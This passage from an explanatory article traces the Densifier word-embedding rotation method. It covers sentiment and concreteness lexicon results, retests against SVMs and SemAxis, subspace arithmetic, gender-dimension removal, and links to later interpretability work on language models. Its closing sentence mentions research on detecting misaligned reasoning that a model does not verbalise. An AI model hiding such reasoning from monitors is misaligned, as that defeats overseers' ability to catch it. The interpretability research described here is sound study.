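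| Dimensions | F1, English tweets | Training speed | F1, Czech reviews | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (original) | 0.623 | 1× | 0.802 | 1× |
| 40 | 0.620 | 21× | 0.801 | 24× |
| 4 | 0.608 | 44× | 0.769 | 83× |

In their abstract, Rothe and colleagues report no loss of information on the tweet task and describe the subspace as 100 times smaller than the original. The results support the claim of no loss for 40 dimensions, a tenfold reduction. At 4 dimensions, F1 fell by 0.015 on tweets. The drop was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that nothing was lost. On the Czech reviews, F1 fell by 0.033, and with about 9,100 test reviews, chance is an unlikely explanation. The network also received word scores from existing sentiment lexicons, which may have made up for some of what the short vectors lacked.

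### Retests on the same vectors

Dufter and Schütze repeated the lexicon experiments with Rothe's code. They removed duplicates, neutral words and any overlap between the training and test lists, and weighted the two kinds of pairs equally. They also added a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap and, like Densifier, scores each word by its position along a single direction.

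| Test list (Kendall's τ) | Densifier, 2016 | Densifier, retest | DensRay | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech sentiment | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.585 |
| German sentiment | 0.654 | 0.636 | 0.631 | 0.677 |
| Spanish sentiment | 0.563 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.576 |
| French sentiment | 0.544 | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.565 |
| English news sentiment | 0.622 | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.625 |
| Twitter, trial data | 0.661 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 |
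| Twitter, Task 10E | 0.654 | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.636 |
| English concreteness | 0.623 | 0.599 | 0.602 | 0.641 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.618 |

Densifier's scores fell on seven of the eight lists. Overlap may have inflated the 2016 results, but too many other details changed to tell from the table. The methods are easier to compare within the retest, where DensRay matches Densifier and the SVM beats both on every list. One likely reason for the SVM's lead is the cancellation described above. An SVM can give little weight to directions in which words of both classes vary widely, whereas DensRay with equal weights mostly uses the direction between the two class averages.

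Densifier was also less reliable. Dufter and Schütze trained it on 40 different samples of the concreteness list at each of several sizes. At 512 and 2,048 words, at least one run did far worse than the rest. They prevented this by leaving out the step that restores Q's orthogonality. They note that Zhao and Schütze (2019), in *A Multilingual BPE Embedding Space for Universal Sentiment Lexicon Induction*, also found it sometimes reasonable to replace the strict orthogonality requirement with a softer penalty.

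### Small corpora and simpler rivals

A word's sentiment depends on the setting. "Soft" is an insult in a sports forum but praise for a toy animal. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, therefore designed SentProp to work with small specialised corpora and about ten seed words for each label. SentProp links each word to its nearest neighbours in the vector space and takes random walks along these links from the seed words. A word gets a positive score if walks from the positive seeds reach it more often than walks from the negative seeds do.

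Two later papers used much of the same setup. In *Bootstrap Domain-Specific Sentiment Classifiers from Unlabeled Corpora*, Mudinas, Zhang and Levene (2018) tried ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression, which also scores words along one direction. In *SemAxis*, An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) subtracted the average vector of the negative seeds from that of the positive seeds and scored each word by its cosine with the result. The table gives the percentage of positive-negative pairs that each method orders correctly.

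| Test lexicon | Words in corpus | Densifier | SentProp | Logistic regression | SemAxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 100 billion | 93.3 | 90.6 | 93.1 | 92.2 |
| Twitter | billions | 90.1 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Finance | 20 million | 80.2 | 91.6 | 94.4 | – |
| English of the 2000s | 20 million | 77.4 | 83.8 | – | – |

Densifier beat SentProp with vectors from very large corpora, though SentProp was slightly ahead on Twitter when neutral words were included (an F1 of 60.1 against 59.4). Densifier fell well behind with the small corpora. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that Densifier suits large corpora and plentiful training data.

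Logistic regression, using the same finance vectors and seed words, found a single direction that ordered 94.4% of the pairs correctly. The finance vectors therefore do contain a good sentiment dimension, which Densifier failed to find. The fault may lie in Densifier's training procedure or in Hamilton and colleagues' own version of the program. Either way, Densifier's poor result is evidence against the program more than against the hypothesis behind it.

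An and colleagues report that SemAxis outperforms Densifier, but the margin is small. When they reran Hamilton's code, Densifier scored 91.0 on standard English and 88.5 on Twitter, below the figures Hamilton and colleagues had published. SemAxis beats the new scores and falls just short of the old ones. The algebra for DensRay predicts this near-equality, since SemAxis directly uses the line between the two averages.

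The choice of seed words can matter more than the choice of method. An and colleagues tried 100 axes with a single word at each end. The axis between "good" and "bad" ordered 92.4% of the pairs correctly, the one between "happy" and "evil" only 67.2%, and the average was 78.2%.

### Formality in translation

Densifier can also be trained on labels other than sentiment. Niu, Martindale and Carpuat (2017), in *A Study of Style in Machine Translation*, adapted it to formality, using 105 formal and 138 informal seed words. They averaged the word scores over each sentence, giving more weight to strongly formal or informal words. The sentence scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.664 with human ratings of formality. The simpler method of comparing cosines with the seed words again did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.660.

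Their French-to-English system generated 1,000 candidate translations of each sentence and reranked them, favouring those close to the formality the user had asked for. It translated one French sentence as "anybody hurt?" at the informal setting and "is someone wounded?" at the formal one. Volunteers compared 42 of these pairs. They saw a difference in formality in 21, and in 20 of those they judged the formal setting's output more formal.

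The errors show the limits of scoring words one at a time. For one sentence, the system gave "how do you do?" as the casual version and "how are you?" as the formal one. The words in "how do you do" are each ordinary, and only the whole phrase is formal.

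## Readable dimensions and the link to interpretability research

Rothe and colleagues name interpretable embeddings as one of their goals for Densifier. They call their work on sentiment, concreteness and frequency "a first step" towards decomposing the whole embedding space into meaningful subspaces, and they hope eventually to divide all the information in a word vector among "a dozen or so" of them. Neither the Densifier paper nor the AutoExtend paper discusses AI safety.

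The 2016 decomposition makes only the labelled properties readable, and they cover very little of the space. With one dimension for each of three properties, training leaves the other 297 of the 300 dimensions unconstrained. Rotating those 297 among themselves would not change the value of Densifier's objective, so their axes are as arbitrary as word2vec's original ones.

### Arithmetic with subspaces

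Rothe and Schütze (2016) explored uses for readable dimensions in a follow-up paper, *Word Embedding Calculus in Meaningful Ultradense Subspaces*. They used Densifier to split the Google News vectors into subspaces for polarity (positive or negative), concreteness, frequency and part of speech, plus a remainder. They gave part of speech eight dimensions because nouns, verbs and adjectives don't form a scale. The remainder holds all other information, such as the fact that "clunker" is a colloquial word for a car.

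Let u be a word's rotated vector, p its polarity part (u with all other coordinates set to zero) and m its part-of-speech part. Each operation computes a new vector and returns the word whose vector is nearest.

| Operation | Vector to search near | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | u − 2p | hate → love |
| Neutral word | u − p | greasy → oleaginous |
| Spectrum | u + xp, for every number x | hate, dislike, like, love |
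| Change of part of speech | u − m + m′, where m′ comes from another word | friend → befriend |

Subtracting a word's polarity component p from its vector once removes the polarity, and subtracting p again gives the word the opposite polarity. The rest of the vector stays fixed, on the hypothesis that antonyms usually differ only in polarity.

Without further adjustment, reversing a word's polarity would often return the same word. Suppose "hate" has length 1 and a polarity coordinate of −0.2. Reversing that coordinate gives a vector whose cosine with "hate" is still 0.92. If "love" has a polarity of 0.2 and a cosine of 0.6 with "hate" in the other dimensions, its cosine with the new vector is only 0.62. For the spectra, Rothe and Schütze therefore multiplied the polarity dimension by 30, which in this example changes the cosines to −0.95 for "hate" and 0.99 for "love". But an unrelated word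 with the same polarity as "love" would then reach 0.97, so they also discarded words too far from the query in the other dimensions.

The spectra depend on the corpus. In news text, the spectrum for "politician" runs from "hypocrite" through "legislator" and "statesman" to "thinker". On Twitter, it starts with "corrupt" and "coward". Among the season words in the news vectors, "fall" is the most negative and "autumn" the most positive. Rothe and Schütze suggest that "autumn" belongs to a higher register in American English. Another likely cause is that "fall" also means a drop, and its single vector mixes the two meanings.

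They tested antonyms on pairs of words that are close neighbours in an embedding space, half of them antonyms and half synonyms. A classifier received three cosines for each pair: in the polarity subspace, in its orthogonal complement and in the whole space. It reached an F1 of 0.82, against 0.66 for an earlier system by Heike Adel and Schütze. Nearly all the gain came from finding more antonyms (88% instead of 58%), while precision hardly changed. In a one-dimensional subspace, a cosine can only be 1 or −1, so the polarity feature shows only whether the two words lie on the same side of zero. The test did not involve finding a word's antonym, so only examples support the formula u − 2p.

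Rothe and Schütze tested the part-of-speech operation directly on 5,200 analogy questions, such as "prediction" − "predict" + "symbolize" = "symbol". Accuracy was 25.6% with ordinary vector arithmetic and 44.3% with the subspace version. In one direction of the noun–verb questions, it rose from 6.6% to 50.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the subspace version, because Densifier was trained on words labelled with their parts of speech and the plain vectors were not. The same eight dimensions were also used as features in a part-of-speech tagger. They did slightly better than all 300 original dimensions in eleven of twelve comparisons and cut memory use from about 500 to 100 gigabytes.

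For polarity spectra, Rothe and Schütze used 35 word lists from a thesaurus, each running from one extreme to its opposite. The polarity dimension ordered the words with an average Spearman correlation of 0.59 to the lists. The correlation was 0.84 for the list from "beautiful" to "ugly", but only 0.13 for the one from "fat" to "skinny". The dimension measures approval, and many opposites differ in other ways. The "fat" to "skinny" list probably scored low because both words are negative, so they sit at the same end of the polarity axis, with the kinder words at the other end. When Rothe and Schütze split this list in two and scored the halves separately, the correlation rose to 0.67. This is consistent with the explanation, although some improvement was to be expected because they chose the best cut for each list.

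### Removing a gender dimension

One can also delete a dimension instead of reversing it. In 2019, Dufter and Schütze used DensRay, their exact version of Densifier, to find a gender dimension and remove it. They measured the cosine similarity of occupation names to "man" and "woman" before and after. Before the removal, "registered nurse" had a cosine of 0.12 with "man" and 0.33 with "woman". The largest gap between the two cosines was 0.23 in favour of "woman", for "actress", and 0.18 in favour of "man", for "maestro". After the removal, the largest gaps were 0.11 and 0.08.

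Dufter and Schütze present this as a qualitative demonstration and leave a rigorous evaluation to future work. The comparison is also easy to pass, because "man" and "woman" differ strongly along the deleted dimension. Deleting it makes their vectors more alike, so every occupation tends to be about equally close to both. Stereotypes could survive in the other dimensions without showing up in cosines with "man" and "woman", for example if "nurse" and "housewife" still have more similar vectors than their meanings justify.

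### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers may call a dimension interpretable because it correlates with a human label, because editing it has the expected effect, or because a model relies on it to produce its output. These claims need different tests, and the Munich papers mostly tested correlation, including in all the lexicon experiments.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistical methods showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Densifier is fairly safe from the simplest version of this problem because Rothe and colleagues scored words that were mostly absent from the training list. If each word had an unrelated random vector, a direction fitted to some words would not predict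 the sentiment of others.

The analogy questions test editing, since answering them involves changing part of a vector and checking which word is nearest. The gender experiment also tests editing, but informally. Both show how an edit affects the geometry of the word vectors, but not how it affects a model's behaviour.

None of the papers tested whether a model relies on the dimension. The experiments with tweets and film reviews come closest, but there Rothe and colleagues trained a new network on the shortened vectors. Its accuracy indicates how much useful information those vectors contain, not whether a network trained on the full vectors would have used the same dimensions. One could test for reliance by deleting the sentiment dimension from word2vec itself and measuring which of its predictions change.

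### Labels and correlated properties

Densifier needs few labeled words, between 80 and 300 according to Rothe and colleagues. But someone must think of the property first, so the method can't be used to discover one that nobody expected. The learned direction also reflects any other difference between the two word lists. If the positive words in a list are more formal than the negative ones, the "sentiment" dimension will partly measure formality.

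A related problem is that Densifier assumes properties do not correlate. The rows of its orthogonal matrix are at right angles even if the properties are not. Suppose sentiment and concreteness are 60 degrees apart. If Densifier's sentiment dimension is exactly right, its concreteness dimension is at least 30 degrees off. Editing a word's sentiment can then also change its concreteness. With sentiment along the horizontal axis, a word at (1, 1) has a true concreteness of 0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 1 = 1.37. Reversing its sentiment moves it to (−1, 1) and lowers its true concreteness to 0.37.

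Densifier's concreteness scores may partly reflect sentiment. The ten most abstract words it found in English news include "reasonable", "optimistic", "satisfied" and "honest", all approving, while the ten most concrete are neutral nouns such as "tree" and "truck". These short lists are weak evidence, and Rothe and colleagues do not report measuring the correlation between concreteness and sentiment.

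### Sums of senses and sparse features

AutoExtend's link to later interpretability work lies in its premise that a word's vector is a sum of sense vectors. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, derived a similar premise from a model of how text arises. In their model, a topic vector drifts slowly as a text goes on, and words whose vectors have a high dot product with it are more likely to appear. A word's vector is then, up to a fixed linear map, the average of the vectors of its contexts. If a word has two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times, the average splits accordingly:

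v ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v₂

No context has to fit both senses, which was the difficulty with explaining AutoExtend's sums by word2vec's logarithms.

Arora and colleagues also tested the premise against independent sense vectors, which AutoExtend did not have. They chose pairs of unrelated words and replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia. They compared the invented word's vector with the one their formula predicts from the vectors of the two original words. With GloVe, a method related to word2vec, the average cosine was 0.91 for 1,000 pairs and 0.77 for 30,000. This suggests that the premise holds fairly well, at least for weighted averages and artificial ambiguity.

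AutoExtend relies on WordNet to choose among the many possible ways to split a word vector. Arora and colleagues instead used sparse coding, which looks for about 2,000 shared directions so that each word vector combines only a few of them. For example, the clothing sense of "tie" shares a direction with "shoe" and "jacket". The directions have no names, so a person has to work out what each one means from the words near it.

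*xSense* (2018) used a neural network for this kind of sparse decomposition of word vectors. Sparse autoencoders now do something similar with the internal activations of language models, rewriting each activation as a combination of a few directions from a much larger learned set. Researchers label the directions by looking at the texts that activate them. Anthropic (2023) used this method because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. AutoExtend is also an autoencoder, but each unit of its code has a dictionary meaning from the start.

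Arora and colleagues had a documented influence on this later work. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. AutoExtend's only apparent link to this work is a resemblance.

### Directions and rotations in language models

The closest modern counterparts to Densifier's dimensions are directions inside language models that correspond to a concept. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a sentiment direction and shows that adding negative multiples of it made a model's completions more negative without destroying their coherence. In a test on film reviews, swapping in the sentiment value from another review at a single layer flipped the model's verdict 53.5% of the time. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, though sentiment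 may also affect the output in other ways.

Rothe and colleagues noted that some tasks may need more than one sentiment dimension, for instance to separate fear, sadness and anger. A study published in April 2026 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence the model's outputs.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks most like Densifier in its mathematical form. *RAVEL* (2024) describes the method as learning an orthogonal matrix and taking the first k dimensions of the rotated space as the feature. The training signal is different. Densifier adjusts its matrix to move labelled words apart, whereas alignment search runs the network on two inputs, copies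 the chosen dimensions from one run into the other, and adjusts the matrix until the output changes as predicted by a hypothesis about the network.

A small network in Geiger and colleagues' paper shows why the rotation matters. The network outputs "true" only if both inputs are 1. It rotates the input pair by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers and outputs "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. The input (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94), with a sum of 0.60, and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28), with a sum of 1.88. If the first hidden number represented the first input, copying it from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run would make the output "true", but the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. If both hidden pairs are rotated back by 20 degrees before the first coordinate is copied, and the result is then rotated again, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true", as predicted.

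In one of their experiments on trained networks, the method found a perfect match with the hypothesis that a network compares the items within each of two pairs and then compares the results. In another, an apparent representation of the relation between two words turned out to be separate representations of each word. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to the language model Alpaca and made the number of dimensions learned rather than manually searched for. Geiger and colleagues credit the idea of looking at a network along rotated axes to Paul Smolensky's 1986 work, so the similarity to Densifier need not mean that Densifier influenced them.

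All these methods still require someone to propose the concept. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, remove this requirement and come closest to the general decomposition that Rothe and colleagues hoped for. They learn an orthogonal matrix that divides the whole space into blocks of dimensions, so that within each block every activation has another one very close to it. They reason that a block holding one variable, such as the current word, forms tight clusters because it takes only certain values, while a block that mixes variables spreads out. In the small language model GPT-2, they found blocks for the current word, the previous word, the position and the topic.

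Huang and Hahn also tested how a model uses these blocks. Given a text that says Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, a model can answer "Literature" from the text or "Physics" from its training. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one block of 256 dimensions affected the answer from training but not the copying from the text, and another block of 64 did the reverse. Huang and Hahn say their search may miss properties with few values, such as sentiment, because it starts from blocks of at least 32 dimensions. Some small blocks also had no clear meaning. They cite other work on subspaces for single concepts but not the Munich papers.

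### Neurons without rotation

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that much of this untangling is unnecessary because individual neurons are already readable. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

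This is consistent with word2vec's axes being arbitrary, because a neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own coordinate. A common function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), the function changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the network computes, so training can favor some axes over others. Word2vec uses its vectors only in dot products and averages, so rotating all of them together doesn't change its predictions. A language model contains both kinds of space. Its layers pass along a running vector, called the residual stream, which they read and write mostly through linear maps, so readable neurons would not make the coordinates of that vector readable.

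Neurons would, however, supply meaningful directions in the residual stream. A neuron that fires adds a fixed vector to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written at Anthropic, examined what these vectors contribute to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it seem unrelated, but its output is the same in both.

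Densifier needs labelled words to find its directions, whereas a model's neurons are already there to use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained methods. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, but neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text. Labels therefore still have an advantage for measuring a known property.

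Other 2026 results also favour neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora (not the Sanjeev Arora of the word-sense work), Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model's expert layers, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

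The remaining neurons may still be too many to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated that measurement on 23 models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood.

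Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words.
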